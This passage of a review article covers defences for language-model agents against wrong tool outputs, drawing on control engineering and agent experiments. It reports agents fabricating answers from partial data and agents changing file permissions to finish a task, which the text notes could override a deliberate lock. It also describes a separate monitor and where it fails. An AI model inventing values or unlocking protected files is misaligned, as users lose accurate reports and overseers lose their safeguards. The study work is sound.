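Language-model agents can notice wrong tool outputs, but they do so too rarely to be the only defence. RITE's silent errors all had the right format and looked plausible, so a schema check would have caught none of them. The agents noticed and tried to address between a fifth and a third. In Kraishan's trials, agents reacted to wrong values about twice as often as to correct results.

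Interpretation can also lead an agent to make repairs that its designer never thought of, which a fixed controller could not do. Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on tasks where they lacked permission to read a file they needed. When agents were allowed to change the file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 0 to 4.2 percent.

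Whether unlocking the file is appropriate depends on why it was locked. The lock in the experiment was an artificial fault, but in a company somebody may have locked the payroll file on purpose. If so, an agent that unlocks it to finish the October bonus has mistaken a safeguard for a fault.

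## Control-engineering practices that carry over

Range checks, flow balances and voting all need some knowledge of what the right value looks like. Other control-engineering practices need less, such as making a broken instrument signal its failure and limiting how far one reading can move the machine. An agent's designer can use these even when a tool returns a store name or a web page. Each works only under a particular condition, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

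### Report a failure instead of returning a damaged value

A temperature transmitter with an internal fault signals the fault instead of sending a doubtful reading. Similarly, a tool could return an error when it has only part of the data. For example, a wrapper that receives 1,000 of 10,000 records would report that the list is incomplete.

Kaynar and colleagues provide the best evidence for this practice. Their agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The researchers injected nine types of fault, and four models completed 2,100 runs that were meant to contain a fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the truth. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. In one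 fabrication, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

Six of the nine faults show how much the outcome varied:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
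| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

These faults didn't all affect the same tools and tasks, so the table alone can't show that partial data causes fabrication. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which the fault hit the same call every time and only the returned content changed. Each version covered 27 tasks, with three runs by each of the four models:

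| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A plain refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

With the refusal, false answers fell and correct answers rose by almost as much, while the share of honest failures hardly changed. Agents seem to have looked for the data elsewhere when the output showed that the call had failed. The empty result did nearly as well as the refusal, and the gap of about 4 points could be chance.

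The benefit varied between models. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25 percent of runs with partial data to zero with a refusal, while the small Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 37 to 33 percent.

The gain in correct answers also depended on each task having a second way to reach the answer. If an agent can get October's sales from only one database, the best it can do after a refusal is stop. Refusing can also withhold data the agent could use. An agent that needs one customer's address may find it in the first 1,000 records, so a better error would include the number of missing records and how to request them.

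The tool must also be able to detect damage to its result. The wrapper can detect missing records from a row count, but it has no sign of damage to report when the query returns Harbour Street.

### Keep the monitor separate from the controller

Many chemical plants have two control systems. One runs the process from minute to minute. The other, the safety system, acts only to shut the process down when a pressure or temperature passes a dangerous limit. The international standard for such plants is IEC 61511. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists reasons for keeping the two systems apart. The main one is to stop a single cause, or a mistake in the control system, from disabling both. Another is that engineers change the control system far more often, and separation lets them do so without affecting the safety system.

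The association says to separate the sensors, the wiring and the final control elements, such as valves, as well as the computers. It also warns that keeping the two systems independent takes extra care when one team builds and maintains both.

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to software that nobody can fully verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified program prevents the fast one from adding, deleting or changing items as it rearranges the list, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on Simplex,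 describes the system as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a machine is correct. Simplex then applies a weaker test and rejects a command only if it might take the machine out of the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary controller that uses older control laws from the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

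This test needs a reliable account of the machine's condition. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) explicitly assume that the plant's states are observable and controllable. An agent's monitor can meet this requirement for some questions. Checking which of 40 returned rows has the highest sales is like checking a sorted list, because the rows contain everything the check needs. But checking whether the rows name the right stores requires information from elsewhere.

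*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether Simplex's guarantees transfer to language models, because a model's failures come from its reasoning instead of broken hardware or explicit logic errors. *ADMITBench* (2026) borrows Simplex's separation for a test of industrial advice, without claiming its formal guarantees. In the test, a model proposes an action, and an independent program decides whether it is admissible and, if not, names the first check it failed.

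### What a separate monitor caught and missed

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor for their agents and measured its effect. The monitor stays idle until an error appears. From then on, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews every step, along with counts of repeated calls and consecutive errors. The monitor can send the agent up to five corrections, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

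The second phase begins when the agent submits its final answer, which goes through up to four checks:

1. A program extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the first check can reject an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any single output.
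4. In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after a rejection. The researchers used code for most checks because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, had worked badly. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

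| | No monitor | Monitor without the fourth check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

Overall, the full monitor removed more than a third of the fabrications and raised the number of correct answers. When the fault was partial data, it removed only about a sixth. Partial data produces no error message, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The recalculation couldn't help either, because a program that adds up the same incomplete set of rows as the agent gets the same total.

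A monitor that relies on the same tool outputs as the agent is like a chemical plant's safety system that has its own computer but shares the control system's pressure gauge. The easiest fix is to give the monitor one reading of its own, such as a row count that it requests directly from the source.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from separation itself. The monitor used a stronger model than any of the agents, and the two weakest agents, both Llama models, gained the most. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, perhaps partly because misreadings of the question during recalculation sometimes caused correct totals to be rejected. The monitor also averaged 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps.

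### Limit what one unconfirmed reading can cause

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of relying too heavily on a single reading. The aircraft's MCAS software pushes the nose down at a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow.

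MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave wrong readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, bad data from one sensor also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

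FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the redesign, describes three main changes to MCAS:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Readings required | one sensor | both sensors, within 5.5° of each other |
| Repetition | a new nose-down command five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | one activation for each period of high angle of attack |
| Total movement | a further step each time, whatever the stabiliser's position | stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |

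The comparison in the first row would have easily caught the Lion Air fault. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the sensor was off by 21°. Boeing set the threshold at 5.5° because two healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can differ somewhat in flight.

With only two sensors, the computer can't determine which one is wrong, so it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. This is reasonable because the aircraft seldom needs MCAS, but it would be a poor response for a function the aircraft needs all the time.

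The other two changes help even when the comparison fails, for example because both sensors have frozen at the same angle. Suppose that one action can do harm of at most $m$ and that one reading can trigger at most $k$ actions. The reading can then cause harm of at most

$$k \times m$$

Before the redesign, MCAS could activate any number of times, because it could act again each time the pilot released the switch. A single activation now moves the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. This limit holds however wrong the sensor reading is and whether or not anybody notices the error. Limits of this kind are especially useful for text, where there is no natural measure of an error's size.

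The redesign also made the aircraft's safety depend less on its pilots' reactions. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had faced the same fault and switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could cope. After the second crash, it required that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. Relying on an agent to notice errors calls for the same caution, because the agents in RITE noticed and acted on only a fifth to a third of silent errors.

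For an agent, a limit can be a maximum payment size, a rule that one lookup can trigger only one payment, or a required confirmation before any action the agent can't undo. Sha and colleagues measure the safety margin of a system with distinct states by the number of hazardous states it must pass through before damage occurs, such as a child-proof cap being pushed down. Keeping a payment as a draft until somebody confirms it adds a similar step between the wrong name and the lost money.

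Confirmation is worth its cost if it prevents more damage than it causes in delay and labour. Let $p$ be the chance that the value is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong values that the confirmation catches, and $L$ the loss from acting on one. A confirmation that costs $c$ pays for itself if

$$p \, d \, L > c$$

If the chance of error is 2 percent, the check catches half of the errors and the bonus is £2,000, the confirmation is worth up to £20. But $d$, the share of errors caught, depends heavily on what the person sees. If the approval screen shows only "Harbour Street, £48,210", the manager has no reason to object and $d$ is close to zero. Adding the bank's card takings beside the name would reveal the mistake.

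Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, take the limit further and never let the model act on its own. The model proposes ways to recover from a fault in a process plant, and separate validators check each proposal before it is carried out. A fast validator confirms that the named valves exist and that the plant can reach the proposed state. A slower one tries the action on a simulated copy of the plant, which can show, for example, that the cooling system isn't strong enough to reach a proposed temperature. The tutorial deliberately reports no performance figures. A simulator of the retail chain's payroll would show the payment going through for any of the 40 stores, so it would not reveal whether the store was the right one.

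The case for limiting consequences rests mostly on engineering experience and simple arithmetic. Kaynar and colleagues graded answers, and most other agent experiments scored answers or completed tasks. These scores don't measure how much damage a spending cap or a confirmation step would prevent.

### Test instruments against known values

A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor without noticing. The investigators couldn't establish whether anyone had tested it properly after installing it, although the FAA found that the existing installation procedure would have revealed the error. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, each operator had to use a special fixture to hold the vanes of both sensors at known angles and check the readings. The repair manual also gained a final independent check.

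A designer can test a tool in the same way, by sending it queries with known answers. Audited sales for a closed month work well because they shouldn't change. A program can run the queries every morning, or before each large payment, and block the tool if an answer is wrong. This test would catch a provider that renamed a field overnight or a database connection that pointed to the practice system.

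Some tests don't need a known answer. A program can check for an ignored filter, like the company-size filter in Li and colleagues' study, by running the search with and without it and raising an alarm if the result counts match.

Calibration works for sensors because their errors are usually similar from one reading to the next. If a vane reads 21 degrees high at two test angles, it will probably read about 21 degrees high between them. Database records don't have this property. You can infer little about one customer's entry from the correct entry for another, so a test can find only faults that affect the records it covers.

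If a fault affects a share $s$ of the records and the designer tests $n$ randomly chosen ones, the chance of finding it is

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

With 20 test queries, the result depends almost entirely on how widespread the fault is:

| Fault | Share of records affected | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ignores every date filter | 100% | 100% |
| An outdated list mixes up some stores | 5% | 64% |
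| A clerk entered one customer's allergy wrongly | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |

More test queries help with the second fault but not the third. The designer can test the tool only on records with known answers, while the agent calls it for an answer it does not have. A fault in the record that holds that answer can therefore remain undetected however many tests the tool passes.

Free text is even harder to check with known-answer queries. A search engine that correctly returns the capital of France may return a page with false information for the next question. Web pages also change, so a test that passed last week can fail this week even though nothing is wrong. Known-answer queries therefore work well for testing a connection, a filter or a conversion, but poorly for testing whether a particular statement is true.

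### Plan the fallback

A control system's response to a failed sensor should be decided in advance. The contents list of IEC (2003), the standard for process plants, includes a separate clause on how a safety system must behave when it detects a fault. The redesigned 737 MAX responds differently to different failures. If a broken circuit disables one angle-of-attack sensor, MCAS continues with the other. If both sensors seem to work but disagree, MCAS switches off and a warning light comes on.

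After a tool fails, an agent can generally retry it, switch to another source, or stop and report the problem. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the right choice is known beforehand. In some tasks, the original tool remains usable, so retrying can work. In others, the environment blocks one tool for the whole task, and the agent has to use a substitute. In the rest, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

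By default, each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40 percent chance of a random fault, up to a limit per task. Six kinds of fault are loud, such as timeouts and server errors, and three are silent: partial data, stale values and factual errors.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The one exception was a small gain on a set of only 50 tasks, which was probably due to chance.

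They then tried two remedies with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The first was a written recovery plan in the agent's prompt. It listed substitute tools, gave rules for when to retry, verify or stop, and estimated how often agents had recovered from each kind of error. The second was training on tasks with faults. The model succeeded on these percentages of 402 tasks that it hadn't trained on:

| | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, with added substitutes |
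|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| With the plan | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| With training | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| With both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

The plan alone helped more than the training, and neither made the model noticeably worse when nothing went wrong. The rules and the list of substitutes provided most of the benefit. On all 1,339 retail tasks, they raised success from 23.2 to 33.7 percent, while the recovery estimates alone raised it only to 24.9 percent. A designer could write such rules for a company's own tools without any training data.

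Part of the gain may be hard to reproduce in practice. In the results above, the researchers updated the recovery estimates after every task, based on whether the benchmark scored the agent as successful. A company seldom gets such a score automatically. With fixed estimates, the full plan still reached 37.8 percent on the larger set, versus 41.6 percent with updates.

The plan helped much less with silent faults:

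| Fault | Original model | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 29.1% |
| Stale value | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Factual error | 33.8% | 29.2% |

The original model did better with silent faults than with loud ones, probably because a silent fault in this benchmark changes only the returned text, whereas a timeout prevents the call from going through. The pattern in the gains is more informative. A rule such as "try again once, then use the other tool" helps only after something prompts the agent to apply it. Training did help with factual errors, on which the model reached 39.8 percent with both remedies, though each figure comes from a single trained model.

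The evidence is weakest for the third option, knowing when to stop, because Chen and colleagues' success rates barely measure it. The underlying benchmarks give no credit to an agent that correctly stops, so the researchers left the impossible tasks out of the scoring. During training, they also gave no reward for stopping, in case the model learned to give up too early.

Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that agents seldom invent an answer after repeated failures. On lasting faults, when agents repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, 82.2 percent of runs ended in an honest failure and 7.0 percent in a fabricated answer. When they repeated it at most once, 20.7 percent ended in a fabricated answer. But only 10.9 percent of the runs with three or more repeats ended in a correct answer, compared with 45.1 percent of those with at most one. The hardest faults probably attracted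 the most retries, so these differences don't show that retrying itself helps or harms.

In the framework described by Vyas and colleagues, when the validator rejects a proposal, it returns the exact reason to the model, which may try again a fixed number of times before a conventional safety routine takes over. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of two plants in which small models found valid recovery decisions quickly enough for this arrangement to work.

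Plants usually have a safe state, such as a closed valve or a stopped pump, but an office task may not. If an agent has issued a refund and the tool for cancelling the order then fails, stopping leaves the customer with both the money and the goods. A fallback plan has to state how to undo the completed steps or finish the remaining ones. The October bonus is an easier case, because the finance team can hold the payment for a day with little harm.

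### Inject faults before deployment

Developers can't know whether an agent's fallback plan works until they make the tool fail and watch what the agent does. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes fault injection as a long-established technique for exposing hidden failures under controlled conditions. For example, Boeing and the FAA tested the redesigned 737 MAX software in a simulator with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading before the aircraft flew passengers again.

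A small program between an agent's model and its tools can delay a response, replace it with an error or alter its content. Kaynar and colleagues made some faults more realistic by removing the agent's permission to read a file, so that the operating system produced the error.

Their records also show why a designer should check that each fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault did trigger, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. With the 17 runs in which the fault never triggered, 101 of the 324 partial-data runs contained no damaged data. If none of those ended in a fabrication, the rate among the other 223 was

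$$\frac{0.383 \times 324}{223} \approx 0.56$$

instead of the reported 38.3 percent. Some of the 101 may have ended in fabrication anyway, so the true figure probably lies somewhere between the two.

The measured benefit also depends on the fault rate in the test. At Chen and colleagues' default setting, where 60 percent of calls are free of random faults, the plan and training together added 22.2 percentage points to the model's success rate. With 95 percent of calls free of random faults, they added 9.0 points. The researchers call the default an intentionally severe stress test. Most commercial tools presumably fail less often, so the benefit to a company should be smaller.

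Tool faults are harder to imitate than a sensor's bias or drift, and invented faults tend to be tidier than real ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor, for example, caught far fewer faults based on real incidents than invented ones.

Injected faults also tend to affect only one call. In Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, there was always a second way to reach the answer. A real fault in the chain's store list would affect every source that depends on it, so a realistic test has to alter all of those sources.

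Zheng and colleagues note that live services, unlike their simulated tools, also have logins, rate limits, vendor-specific error messages and calls with lasting side effects. They expect their general findings to transfer to live services, but not their exact success rates.

A company's own past faults are the most realistic ones it can inject. Vyas and colleagues recommend recording them and replaying the whole set whenever the language model changes, since a provider may update a model without notice. They would judge each replay by whether the validator accepts the proposed action, not by whether the wording matches. The set will not include faults the company failed to notice.

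### Attach source, time and status to each value

Zheng and colleagues' recommendation for tools goes further than an aircraft's status bits, because it adds the source and the freshness of each value.

For the October bonus, the sales database might return these fields with its answer:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Answer | Harbour Street, £48,210 |
| Sales recorded up to | 31 October |
| Store list last updated | 3 March |
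| Rows used | 40 of 40 |
| Status | complete |

If the chain renumbered its stores in June, a program can compare the answer's timestamp with the date of that change and reject the answer before the model reads it. Checking the name or the amount could not catch this error. Timestamps would also expose the kind of stale value that RITE had to leave out.

A program should make the comparison where it can, because models are better at reading such labels than at acting on them. When Zheng and colleagues tested models under faulty runtime conditions, the models correctly judged in 94.9 percent of cases whether a call was worth retrying and identified the type of failure in 91.7 percent, but recovered the right final result in only 73.8 percent.

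One small experiment suggests that clear labels can help a model considerably. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the names of some tools with obscure ones, GPT-5.4-mini completed 21 of 30 tasks. When they printed the familiar name beside each obscure one, it completed all 30. They labeled only the tools, though, and didn't test the effect of adding a source or a date to the values that tools return.

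Labels can also be wrong. The FAA uses the term "valid erroneous" for false data that an aircraft's sensor unit marks as valid, for example because of a bent vane or bad calibration. Similarly, many programs stamp a value with the time of the query instead of the time somebody last checked the record, so a price from last year can look a second old. A web page may show no date, or a date its author chose to make the page look current.

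### Where the conditions hold

The table compares the practices for structured data such as database rows, free text such as web pages, and records that exist in only one place. "Argument only" means that the support comes from engineering cases and reasoning, not from the agent experiments.

| Practice | Condition | Structured data | Free text | Single-source record | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
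| Report a failure | The tool can detect that its result is damaged | Often, from row counts and required fields | Seldom | For missing data, but not for a wrong entry | Good: the payload experiment by Kaynar and colleagues |
| Separate monitor | The monitor has data or rules that the fault doesn't affect | For totals and copied values | Seldom | Only with a second record | Good overall, weak for partial data |
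| Limit consequences | The designer can cap, delay or undo the action | Yes | Yes | Yes, but confirmation needs other evidence | Argument only |
| Known-answer tests | The fault also affects the test queries | For faults across the whole tool | Seldom | Not for an error in one entry | Argument only |
| Planned fallback | Something detects the fault, and another route or a safe stop exists | Often | Often, if the other pages aren't copies | Only a retry or a safe stop | Good for retrying and switching; missing for stopping in Chen and colleagues' scores |
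| Fault injection | Injected faults resemble real ones | For errors and missing fields | Doubtful | Partly, if the test alters every copy | Exposes weaknesses; evidence that it predicts reliability in use is missing |
| Source, time and status | The source records them accurately | Usually possible | Seldom | Yes, but a correct label can accompany a wrong entry | Recommended but not tested by Zheng and colleagues |
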